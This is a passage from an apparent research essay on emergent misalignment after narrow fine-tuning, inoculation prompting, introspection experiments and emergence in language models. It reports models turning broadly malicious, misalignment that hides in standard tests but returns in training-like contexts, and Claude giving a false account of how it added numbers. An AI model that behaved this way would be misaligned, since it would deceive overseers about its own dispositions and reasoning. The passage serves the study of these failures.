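Setting $g=1$ and $n=0$ gives the same loss as $g=0$ and $n=4$. But gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts each quantity in proportion to its effect on the loss. Starting from zero, it keeps $g$ four times as large as $n$ and reaches the target at $g\approx0.94$ and $n\approx0.24$. The general change then supplies $4\times0.94=3.76$ of the 4 units, or 94%. In this example, the model becomes broadly malicious because pre-training has made that the easier way to get insecure code, not because the loss rewards malice.

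Zhang and colleagues' own experiments are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it. In most cases, the further the loss fell on the narrow data, the more broadly misaligned the model became. They also tried several learning rate schedules to look for a solution with an equally low loss and less misalignment, but found no good example. They note that all their runs might have ended in the same solution, so their methods may have missed a better one.

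One of their results doesn't fit well with the story about malicious characters. They trained models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum, using either the highest-voted or the lowest-voted answer to each question. The lowest-voted answers caused more misalignment, but the highest-voted ones also caused some, even though a good chemistry answer is little evidence of a malicious character. Some of the effect may therefore come from models forgetting earlier training, although forgetting can't explain the results with GPT-4o.

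### Asking for the bad behaviour

If the general change comes from what the training answers imply about a character, then a different explanation for those answers should prevent it. The security-course control already suggested this. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a general method. They add an instruction to show the unwanted trait to each example before training, then remove the instruction when they test the model.

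The simplest experiment trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without added instructions, the model learned both habits. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", it learned to use capitals but answered new questions in English. When they included an instruction about capitals instead, it learned to answer in Spanish but without the capitals.

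In the emergent misalignment experiments, researchers added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three sets of training data. One set contained insecure code, another cheating on tasks, and the third only odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on each set without the instruction had caused broad misalignment, but very little of it remained when the instruction was added. The models still had the narrow habits from the training data, even when nothing in the test prompt asked for them.

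The effect depended on the instruction's meaning. An instruction that described the flaws in the code also worked, while a very similar one that didn't mention them failed. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first taught a small model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The instruction "You are Bob" then helped prevent the model from learning to speak Spanish, though a matching experiment with a character called Alice and capital letters worked less well.

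Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the training answers less surprising, so training pushes the model less towards a general change. In the toy calculation, an instruction that supplied 3 of the 4 units would leave 1 for training, and the general change would supply 0.94 units instead of 3.76. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites a finding by Wichers and colleagues that fits this explanation, which is that instructions that bring out a trait more strongly before training also do more to prevent it afterwards.

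Less surprise can't be the whole explanation, because in the toy calculation it would weaken the narrow habit by the same proportion, and the narrow habits survived. Tan and colleagues suggest that they may have survived because the instruction described the broad trait rather than the narrow one. The instruction would then account for the apparent malice of the answers but not for the particular flaws in the code, which training would still have to teach. This is close to the idea of fine-tuning as conditioning, which Marks and colleagues use to explain the result. They also describe a case without malice, in which a model trained to use archaic bird names began to say that the United States has 38 states, and both habits suit someone living in the nineteenth century.

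This explanation fits the recorder solos less well, because bad taste is weak evidence of wanting to harm people. Tan and colleagues propose that the model somehow perceives malice in such answers. That could be true, but without a separate way to measure what the model perceives, the proposal explains the result only after the fact.

Inoculation also doesn't remove everything the model has learned. Tan and colleagues found that a short system prompt about writing code could bring the broad misalignment back. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) also found that, after several supposed remedies, including inoculation and further training on good data, models looked aligned in standard tests but became misaligned when the context resembled their training. It cites a more favourable result from Anthropic, in which inoculation reduced broad misalignment by 75% to 90% in the kind of reinforcement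 learning the company uses for its own models.

Internal states give some help in predicting when the misalignment will return. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts brought back more of the suppressed behaviour when their activations were closer to those from the original instruction. Similarity between activations predicted the behaviour's return better than similarity between the texts. The model seems to have learned the bad behaviour together with a condition for showing it, and the condition is easier to recognize in the activations than in the words.

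### How much of the chain holds

The link from training data to broad behaviour is well supported because several groups have reproduced it with matched controls. Experiments also support the link from internal states to behaviour. When researchers strengthened, weakened or removed the states, the misalignment changed. The claim that the states come from villains in the pre-training text is an inference from similar documents. The claim that they grow because they are an efficient way to lower the loss is a better-supported inference, though the evidence comes from a narrow range of fine-tuning methods.

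Some researchers doubt that the states are as stable as this suggests. Wang and colleagues removed nearly all the misalignment from GPT-4o with just 35 steps of training on secure code or good health advice, which made the old character seem easy to restore. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports similarly fast recoveries in its own models and attributes them largely to differences in the length of the training answers. After correcting for length, it could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again, and it finds only limited evidence for stable internal signs of misalignment. These results are a good reason to repeat the recovery experiments with answers of equal length, but they don't explain why removing a few directions during training prevented misalignment altogether.

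Researchers also disagree about what kind of change the persona account should describe. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning both moves the Assistant towards a darker character and damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that persona selection doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be. A coherent villain would presumably be malicious in most conversations, but Betley and colleagues' model answered 94% of the questions on their longer list without showing misalignment.

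Emergent misalignment supports realization better than it supports the other possible outcomes. Some internal states of these models play much of the role of a malicious character, since bad training data strengthens them and they cause harmful answers on many subjects. A reduction would need a short list of such states, but the list already differs between models and between kinds of bad data. The evidence also concerns a disposition to write in a certain way. A model that proposes robbing a bank may have no desire for anyone to rob one. To show such a desire, researchers would have to find that the model pursues harm by different means when its first attempt fails.

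## What to do when the two descriptions disagree

The internal states behind emergent misalignment mostly fit the interpretive description, since features that are active for villains also make models write like villains. But the two descriptions can contradict each other, and then at least one of them has to be revised.

Suppose a model's output describes adding two numbers by carrying the one, but its activations contain no sign of carrying. We could revise the interpretation to say that the model added in some other way. We could call the case a malfunction and claim that the model normally carries. We could stop taking "knows how to add" to imply knowing how one did it. Or we could stop attributing methods to the model, as an eliminativist would. Any of these might be right, but someone who always picks the most convenient one can protect any interpretation from any evidence. A revised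 interpretation should therefore make new predictions, and a claim of malfunction needs independent evidence of how the model normally works.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues found a case like this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When it added 36 and 59, one group of features estimated the sum at about 92. Another group determined that the last digit was 5, because the numbers end in 6 and 9. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and Claude answered 95. When asked how it got this answer, Claude said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The researchers also traced the answer in this longer conversation and found the same features, so Claude had described its own calculation incorrectly.

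When Claude adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, it uses a feature that is also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. In one citation, Claude had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

So we can keep the claim that Claude knows the sum, but not the claim that it carried the one. By Weber's two tests, Claude's explanation is adequate as to meaning but not causally adequate. We could call the explanation a malfunction only if Claude sometimes carried without writing the steps down. It probably isn't a lie either, because Claude would have to represent the method it really used in order to lie about it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text,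 and learned to add by a separate process.

The mechanistic description might also need revising. Lindsey and colleagues studied a replacement model that imitates Claude imperfectly. Their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts, and they chose their published examples from these. For the rest, they had no comparable account to check Claude's explanations against. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, add that researchers bring their own categories to such replacement models and can easily mistake those categories for the original model's.

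Pafla and colleagues think that a useful explanation should tell people what would happen if they changed one thing. The two accounts of Claude's addition differ in this way. Forgetting to carry makes the answer 10 too low, but only if the last digits add up to 10 or more. A poor rough estimate could produce the same error for 32 + 43, where there is nothing to carry. If the estimate were 69, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 65 instead of 75.

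### People also make up reasons

In "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers choosing the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have influenced them. Psychologists call such false but sincere explanations confabulation. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by citing plausible causes, so an outsider would give much the same explanation.

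Claude's account of carrying fits this well, since most people would guess that it added that way. The stocking experiment is weak evidence that shoppers have no preferences, and Claude's mistake is equally weak evidence that it has no beliefs about numbers. But the comparison is only partly reassuring, because people who add two numbers in deliberate steps can usually report the steps correctly, and Claude misreported how it added.

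*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a closer parallel. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a reply by Claude Opus 4.1, where it made no sense. When asked whether it had meant to say the word, Claude said it was an accident. But when Lindsey also added a pattern for bread to the activations before the inserted word, Claude said it had meant to say it and made up a reason. Adding the pattern after the word had no similar effect. Claude's claim that it meant to say the word therefore depended on an earlier internal state, even though the reason was invented.

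### Detecting a planted thought

Lindsey's main experiment tested introspection, the ability to report one's own internal states. He told models that researchers could inject "thoughts" into them, added the activation pattern for a word such as "dust", and asked whether they noticed anything. A model succeeded only if it reported the thought before mentioning the word, because otherwise it could have inferred the word from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1 did this in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, with no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. In one failed trial, the injected word was "ocean", and the model said "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed" after denying that it had detected anything.

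Later experiments separated detecting an injected thought from naming it. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested 821 words on two large open-weight models. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B detected the injection in up to 53.9% of its usable replies but named the right word in at most 13.9%. Of its wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is, which they compare to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their own behavior.

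Some of the detections may be false. In one setting, an injection also made Qwen claim 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. Lederman and Mahowald still think the effect is real, because Qwen reported injected thoughts more often than that. But this kind of error can occur even if the model never reports an injected thought in trials without an injection.

A model may also detect something unusual without detecting its own state. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials in which the prompt told a model that it was obsessed with some concept, but its activations were unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B often reported these as injected thoughts. When it could also answer that someone had manipulated the text, it performed near chance. Singh and colleagues point out that a program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some number passed a threshold.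 Its reports would be accurate, but it would not represent its own states as such.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, reply that detecting an internal change can be introspection if the report depends on the change and doesn't translate it directly into an answer. They asked three smaller models which of ten positions in a prompt contained an injected concept. Average accuracy was 44% to 66%, compared with 10% for guessing, but they kept only the concepts that the models located best. When nothing was injected, the models still named a position 11% to 37% of the time.

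This dispute is partly about what "introspection" should mean, but it also matters in practice, because a model that confuses an odd prompt with tampering is unreliable at reporting tampering. It seems best to split the term into noticing a change, locating it, naming it and explaining one's own behaviour. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) supports part of this split, finding that noticing an injection and naming it depended on largely different mechanisms in different layers of Gemma 3 27B.

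A model's denial can also conflict with its internal states. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, removing the direction associated with refusals raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The paper suggests that post-training had taught the model to deny having thoughts. *Latent Introspection* reports signs of detection in a model's middle layers while its text denied any injection. Giving the model accurate information about introspection raised its sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only a 0.6% increase in false alarms. A model's denial is therefore also a claim to check against its activations.

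### Mistakes that no human character would make

Some chat models have stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Marks and colleagues also describe asking Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model agreed in its written reasoning, but began its answer by saying no, then corrected itself and apologized. Few human characters would make such mistakes, so they seem to count against the persona selection model, which explains a chat model's behaviour mainly by the Assistant's traits.

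Marks and colleagues reply that in these cases the network portrays the Assistant badly. They compare this to a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known better. The line would count against their account only if it had some other purpose, such as sending readers a coded message. They suggest that, in the sum example, the network represents the Assistant both as knowledgeable and as someone who answers "no" to simple arithmetic questions, perhaps because they look like trick questions. This conflict might explain the strange behavior.

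Linguists reason similarly when they say that someone who gets lost in a long sentence still knows the grammar. They can defend this claim because such errors depend on memory load and become rarer when the person has pen and paper. Without evidence of this kind, no behaviour could count against the persona account, because its supporters could treat humanlike behaviour as confirmation and attribute everything else to the network.

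To prevent this, researchers should use evidence other than the Assistant's mistakes to find out what the network can't do. If the network has trouble comparing decimals, it should have the same trouble when it writes lines for a mathematics teacher in a novel or fills in a table with no characters at all. The trouble should also shrink when the model can work in steps. If the teacher reliably gets the comparison right and the Assistant gets it wrong under the same conditions, the network's inability doesn't explain the Assistant's mistake.

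The sum needs a different test, because Claude had just got it right. If it said "no" because it suspected a trick, it should say "no" less often when a parent asks it to check a child's homework. If it says "no" just as often there, the answer looks like a habit unrelated to any character, which should count against the persona account. If a model's mistakes consistently helped it avoid tasks it disliked, they would look more like the coded message than like clumsiness.

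Even when the reply passes these tests, it limits what we can predict from the character. If the Assistant is supposed to know that 9.9 is larger but the network can't portray this, we can't use that knowledge to predict what the model will write. The more tasks we excuse this way, the less of the model's behavior the character explains.

### Several mechanisms behind one word

When a model adds correctly, people may say that it understands addition. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) treat understanding as grasping connections and divide it into three tiers. Conceptual understanding means representing different appearances of a thing with one feature, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does for photographs and for descriptions in several languages. State-of-the-world understanding means connecting such features in ways that match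 the facts, as the Othello network does when it tracks the board. Principled understanding means replacing separate facts with a compact procedure that produces them.

Their main example of principled understanding is a small transformer that learned addition modulo 113, in which counting returns to 0 after 112. For example, 55 + 71 = 126, which becomes 13. This was a case of grokking, and the network began to get new sums right only after about 10,000 passes through its training examples. Researchers found that it had learned to treat numbers as angles on a circle and to add them by combining rotations. For numbers $a$ and $b$, it scores each candidate answer $c$ by

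$$\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}$$

where $k$ sets how fast the angle turns. With $k=1$, the correct answer 13 scores 1 and the wrong answer 12 scores 0.998, which is too close to be reliable. The network therefore adds up the scores for five values of $k$, so that only the correct answer scores highly on all of them.

Large models rarely rely on a single procedure like this. Beckmann and Queloz describe a "motley mix" of general procedures, rules of thumb and memorized text, working in parallel. When Claude completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", words like "sport" activate features for many sports, while the name strengthens the feature for basketball and suppresses the others. The mix can also change during a task. The Othello network seems to rely less on its representation of the board in the last few moves, when simpler rules may be enough.

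In another case, researchers found a circuit that handles the logical form of arguments correctly, but other mechanisms that respond to the arguments' content can override it. Models accept a valid argument about apples being fruits more readily than an equally valid one about apples being institutions.

We can keep a word even after finding several mechanisms behind it. Psychologists studied a patient, Henry Molaison, who improved at tracing shapes in a mirror but couldn't remember having practised. They divided memory into kinds, which was useful because it predicted which abilities other patients would keep. Beckmann and Queloz likewise want finer distinctions within understanding. They cite an experiment that removed weights important for only a few inputs. The model lost much of its ability to recite text and answer questions from memory, but its logical reasoning largely survived. Distinguishing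 kinds of mechanism can therefore help predict which abilities a model will keep, and this favours splitting the concept of understanding over eliminating it.

When the two descriptions disagree, we can't use "understands" in one of its ordinary ways. When a student solves many different problems, we conclude that she understands the subject and trust her with the next one. Beckmann and Queloz argue that we can't do this with a language model, because even broad success might come from many shallow rules. People use such rules too, and they tend to accept bad arguments for conclusions they already believe. Beckmann and Queloz reply that people can override their shortcuts and look for a few principles that explain many facts. That may be only a difference of degree. Researchers could measure it by telling a model to judge arguments only by their form and checking whether the logical circuit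 then determines its answers.

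## Judging whether the interpretive description is emergent

Most of what a language model does depends on many mechanisms, so people often say that its understanding or character "emerges" from them. They may mean that these traits follow from the mechanisms in a complicated way, that they don't follow from the mechanisms at all, or only that they appeared suddenly as models grew. Only the second meaning would make the mechanistic and interpretive descriptions impossible to reconcile.

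### Weak and strong emergence

The philosopher C. D. Broad defended a strong kind of emergence in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925). He imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical ability who knows the exact structure of ammonia. The archangel could predict what ammonia does to the nose and the nerves, but not what it smells like. A property is strongly emergent if nobody could deduce it, even from complete knowledge of the parts and their arrangement.

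In "More Is Different" (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same basic laws, but denied that anyone could start from those laws and work out the rest of science. He argued that we need new concepts to understand how large collections of particles behave.

*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) precisely defines a modest form of emergence. A state of a system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rules for the parts and the outside conditions, but only by simulating the system step by step. In the Game of Life, a five-cell pattern called a glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so one can calculate without simulating it that it will have moved 100 cells after 400 steps. Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, throws off debris and gliders in all directions, and people had to simulate it to find out that it stops growing after 1,103 steps.

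*Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports an objection that this definition only describes what people can know. Bedau answers that the definition concerns which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them. Even a being that could calculate at any speed would have to go through the steps.

Claude's refusal to write the bleach advertisement is probably weakly emergent, since the only known way to derive its exact wording from the weights is to run the network. But the same is true of the gibberish an untrained network produces, so weak emergence is not evidence for an interpretation. If researchers found a shortcut, such as a danger state that reliably predicts refusals, the fact that Claude refuses would look less emergent, and the interpretation would be better supported.

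Bedau contrasts his definition with one in which a property of the whole acts directly on the parts, through a power that doesn't come from them. He calls this "uncomfortably like magic" and sees no use for it in science. If the Assistant's honesty had such a power over the network, some activations would differ from the results of the network's own arithmetic. Researchers can check this by recording every activation, redoing the arithmetic and comparing the two. They can also fix the random numbers that select the tokens. Repeated runs sometimes differ slightly, but this is because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order.

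Because we can redo the arithmetic that produces a language model's output, there is little room for strong emergence in its behaviour. Nobody can do this with a brain. The argument doesn't affect Broad's example, because a smell is an experience, and redoing the arithmetic wouldn't show whether a model has experiences.

### Deducing something new

Butterfield (2011), in *Less is Different*, argues that a system can show both emergence and reduction, though people often treat emergence as the failure of reduction. He defines emergence as robust behaviour that is new compared with that of the parts or of smaller systems, and reduction, much as Nagel did, as deduction with the help of definitions. He argues that new behaviour can appear as some number, such as the number of parts, goes to infinity, and that we can deduce what happens in that limit. This is his answer to the objection that we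 cannot deduce anything new because a valid deduction only draws out what the premises contain.

One of his examples is a roulette wheel that Henri Poincaré analysed. Suppose that the wheel is biased, so that the chance of stopping at a point rises in proportion to its distance round the circle from a starting mark. If $N$ red sectors alternate with $N$ black ones of the same size, beginning with red at the mark, then

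$$P(\text{red})=\frac12-\frac{1}{4N}$$

With one sector of each colour, red comes up 25% of the time. With 18 of each, it comes up 48.6% of the time, and in the limit exactly half the time. These equal chances are new, because the two-sector wheel doesn't have them, and robust, because any other smooth bias leads to the same limit, but we have still deduced them. Nobody can build a wheel with infinitely many sectors, but 18 of each colour already bring the chances close to equal. Butterfield thinks only this approximate behaviour, before the limit, is physically real.

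A persona could be emergent in the same sense. No single weight is sarcastic, and a model's sarcasm may persist when the prompt is reworded or the output is sampled randomly, but researchers might still derive it from the network. Calling a persona emergent therefore doesn't rule out reducing it. Butterfield's companion paper, *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience* (2011), also distinguishes emergence from supervenience, in which the lower-level facts fix the higher-level ones.

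### Abilities that appear suddenly

In machine learning, "emergent" usually refers to a sudden gain in ability. "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. "Large Language Models and Emergence" (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives the example of three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

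In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that such jumps can come from the measure. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, accuracy can leap while the probability of the right tokens improves smoothly. Suppose that an answer is ten tokens long and counts as right only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability $p^{10}$:

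| Accuracy per token | Answers that are fully right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

A researcher who looked only at full answers would see almost no improvement for a long time and then a sudden jump. The jump matters to someone who needs a correct sum, but it doesn't show that anything changed abruptly inside the model.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a jump survives a change of measure, data and prompt, and whether experiments on the model's internals reveal a new mechanism. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the choice of measure explains only some of the reported jumps. Others also appear in continuous measures, in the loss on single examples and in internal states.

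Luck in training explains part of what remains. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers, using different random seeds, to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, those that had learned to handle longer numbers and those that hadn't. The groups were still visible when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure based on the loss. Beyond a minimum size, the share of successful runs rose fairly gradually with size. If it rises from 40% at one size to 60% at the next, the typical run goes from failure to success, and researchers who train one model of each size will probably report a jump.

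Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied what changes inside a model at such a moment. They used Pythia models of five sizes, with ten training runs of each. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All the models of the two largest sizes learned it, though at different points in training, while some of the smaller models never did. The probability of the right answer rose sharply between one saved version of a model and the next, just as some attention heads learned to look at the previous token and at the earlier copy of the sequence. They then copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the version after the jump into the version before it. This recovered most of the improvement, which is good evidence that those patterns were what the earlier version lacked.

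### Gradual change behind a sudden improvement

Grokking shows that performance can jump even when the internal change is gradual. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied the small transformer that learned to add modulo 113 by combining rotations. After a long plateau, its accuracy on new sums rose sharply. Someone who saw only its accuracy might have said that the network had suddenly understood addition.

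After Nanda and colleagues worked out the final procedure, they measured how much earlier versions of the network relied on it. Barez and colleagues call this kind of quantity a progress measure. The rotation mechanism had been growing throughout the long plateau, while the network still relied on memorized answers. Accuracy on new sums jumped when the mechanism was complete and training removed the memorized answers.

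One explanation is that the two mechanisms competed. Training included weight decay, which constantly pushes weights towards zero and so favours whichever mechanism can get the right answers with smaller weights. The rotation mechanism takes longer to learn, but it needs smaller weights than memorization when there are many sums to get right. Barez and colleagues report that this explanation correctly predicted a new effect called ungrokking, in which a network that has learned the general procedure goes back to memorizing when it trains further on far fewer examples.

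Barez and colleagues warn that the numbers may not carry over to language models, which train on much more data and make far fewer passes through it. Nearly all progress measures were also devised in hindsight. Nanda and colleagues knew what to look for because they had already reverse-engineered the trained network. A team that wanted early warning of a new ability would have to choose its measure before the ability appeared.

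The sudden switches of persona in long prompts have a similar explanation, because evidence can build up steadily before the answers change. So how suddenly a behaviour appears is a poor guide to whether it needs a higher-level description.

### When a higher level is independent

A better reason to give a level of description its own standing is that people can use it without looking below. When a computer runs the command `c = a + b`, the value of c depends on the values of a and b, and not on what individual electrons are doing. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, turn this idea into a definition. Let $X$ be the full lower-level state of a system and $Z$ a summary of it. The level of $Z$ is closed if

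$$I(Z_{\text{past}};Z_{\text{future}})=I(X_{\text{past}};Z_{\text{future}})$$

where $I(A;B)$ is the number of bits of uncertainty about $B$ that knowing $A$ removes. In words, the summary's own past predicts its future as well as the full details do.

Rosas and colleagues give the example of a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, one molecule is picked at random and may move to the other chamber. If 30 of 40 molecules are on the left, the chance of picking one of those is 75%, whichever 30 they are, so the count is closed. They prove that closure for prediction also gives control, so someone who wants to influence future counts needs only to set the present one. The proof applies only if $X$ includes everything relevant. That is hard to guarantee for a brain, but researchers can record the whole state of a language model.

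Closure alone is too easy to achieve. A summary that never changes is closed, and so is pure noise, because the details don't help predict either one. Rosas and colleagues therefore also ask what computation a level carries out, and classify these cases as trivial. *Emergence* (2025), a review, finds it unclear how closure relates to novelty, which many definitions of emergence require.

Rosas and colleagues don't discuss personas, but their definition suggests a test. After each reply in many conversations, a judge could record which persona the model was writing as and how strongly it showed certain traits. One predictor would use this record and an equally coarse summary of the user's messages to predict the persona in the next reply. A second predictor would also use the model's activations. Suppose the average loss on new conversations is 0.40 bits for the first predictor and 0.15 bits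 for the second. The activations then supply 0.25 bits that the record and summary lack, so the level isn't closed. If both losses are 0.40 bits, the level may be closed, or the second predictor may have failed to find useful information in the activations.

The conversations would have to include changes of persona, because a model that always writes as the Assistant would pass trivially, like the summary that never changes. Researchers should also reword prompts without changing the persona and check whether the next reply stays in character.

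Lower-level details probably affect behaviour in ways the persona doesn't capture, since activations predicted the return of bad behaviour after inoculation better than the texts did. If these effects are small, the persona may still be useful, because a real pattern can have exceptions. Their size would show how much someone who knows only the persona misses.

### What emergence should require of language models

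Krakauer and colleagues wouldn't accept good predictions from outside as enough. They think that talk of emergence in language models should refer to a small set of internal variables that explain or predict the behaviour and make the individual weights and activations unnecessary for doing so. They list five signs:

- a new organization that appears as the system grows
- an abrupt transition to such an organization
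- compressed representations that the system itself uses
- a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities
- abilities that carry over from one task to another.

They expect at least some of these in any real case.

Their reason is that language models acquire structure differently from a fluid. Water molecules are all alike, and nobody adjusts them one by one to make waves. Training adjusts every weight, using a vast amount of human writing, so it may in effect program an ability into the network piece by piece. In the extreme case, a language model would store something for every detail of the world and would need no simpler internal model of it.

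Krakauer and colleagues consider the Othello network's representation of the board a possible example of emergence through compression. They note, however, that another study described it as a large collection of rules of thumb. They call the evidence that the network uses the representation weak. That seems too harsh, since changing the representation changed the network's moves.

Some describe everyday psychology as a successful higher-level theory of people, because talk of beliefs and desires often predicts what someone will do. People relied on that theory for thousands of years without knowing anything about neurons, so such a theory can be useful without evidence about internal mechanisms. But there is good reason to be stricter with language models, because their training text is full of writing by people with beliefs and desires, and a model could reproduce much of it without having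 the same internal organization.

### Whether to look inside for explanations

In 1637, Descartes wrote that no machine could ever reply sensibly to whatever people said to it. Noam Chomsky thought that science was still no closer to explaining how people do this. Fodor was equally pessimistic about explaining general reasoning, in which anything a person knows may affect any conclusion. Sripada (2026), in *AI and the Retreat of Mysterianism About the Mind*, argues that language models have changed the situation because they can both converse and reason in these ways, and researchers can inspect, damage, retrain and compare them. Sripada grants that building something isn't the same as understanding it, and that explaining how a model uses language wouldn't by itself explain how people do, but he thinks models and people probably share some principles.

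He is right that we can now ask how a particular machine does these things, rather than whether any machine could. But being able to look inside the machine doesn't remove Fodor's difficulty. If almost anything in the prompt and the weights can affect a reply, the explanation may not divide into parts that are easy to work with. Researchers have so far had the most success explaining narrow cases such as sums and rhymes.

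Pafla and colleagues think that looking inside a model is the wrong way to find explanations people can use. In one of their examples, a clinic uses a points system to decide whether someone with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. It gives one point for an abnormal heart tracing, one for raised troponin (a sign of heart damage), and half a point for being over 65. It subtracts a point for a clear cause unrelated to the heart. Patients with at least two points see the specialist. A 70-year-old with an abnormal tracing has 1.5 points, and a raised troponin result would bring the total to 2.5, enough to see the specialist. Everyone can see what would change the decision. The clinic then adds a chatbot. When a doctor asks it what would happen if only the troponin result changed, it replies that this depends on the overall picture.

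They argue that a list of internal features rarely gives chatbot users anything they can change with predictable effects. They limit this claim to everyday use and accept that looking inside a model helps specialists find and fix faults. Their argument therefore conflicts with Sripada's less than it appears to. A scientist studying how a model reasons needs a different explanation from a doctor who wants to know what would change its advice.

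The doctor's problem is that the chatbot's reasons lack closure. Two patients who match on every reason it gives might still get different advice, whereas the clinic's decision depends only on the four items in its score. To give the doctor a dependable rule, a designer would have to find out what else in the record affects the answer. Changing many records one item at a time would reveal some of these influences, and examining the model's internals might reveal others that nobody had thought to test.
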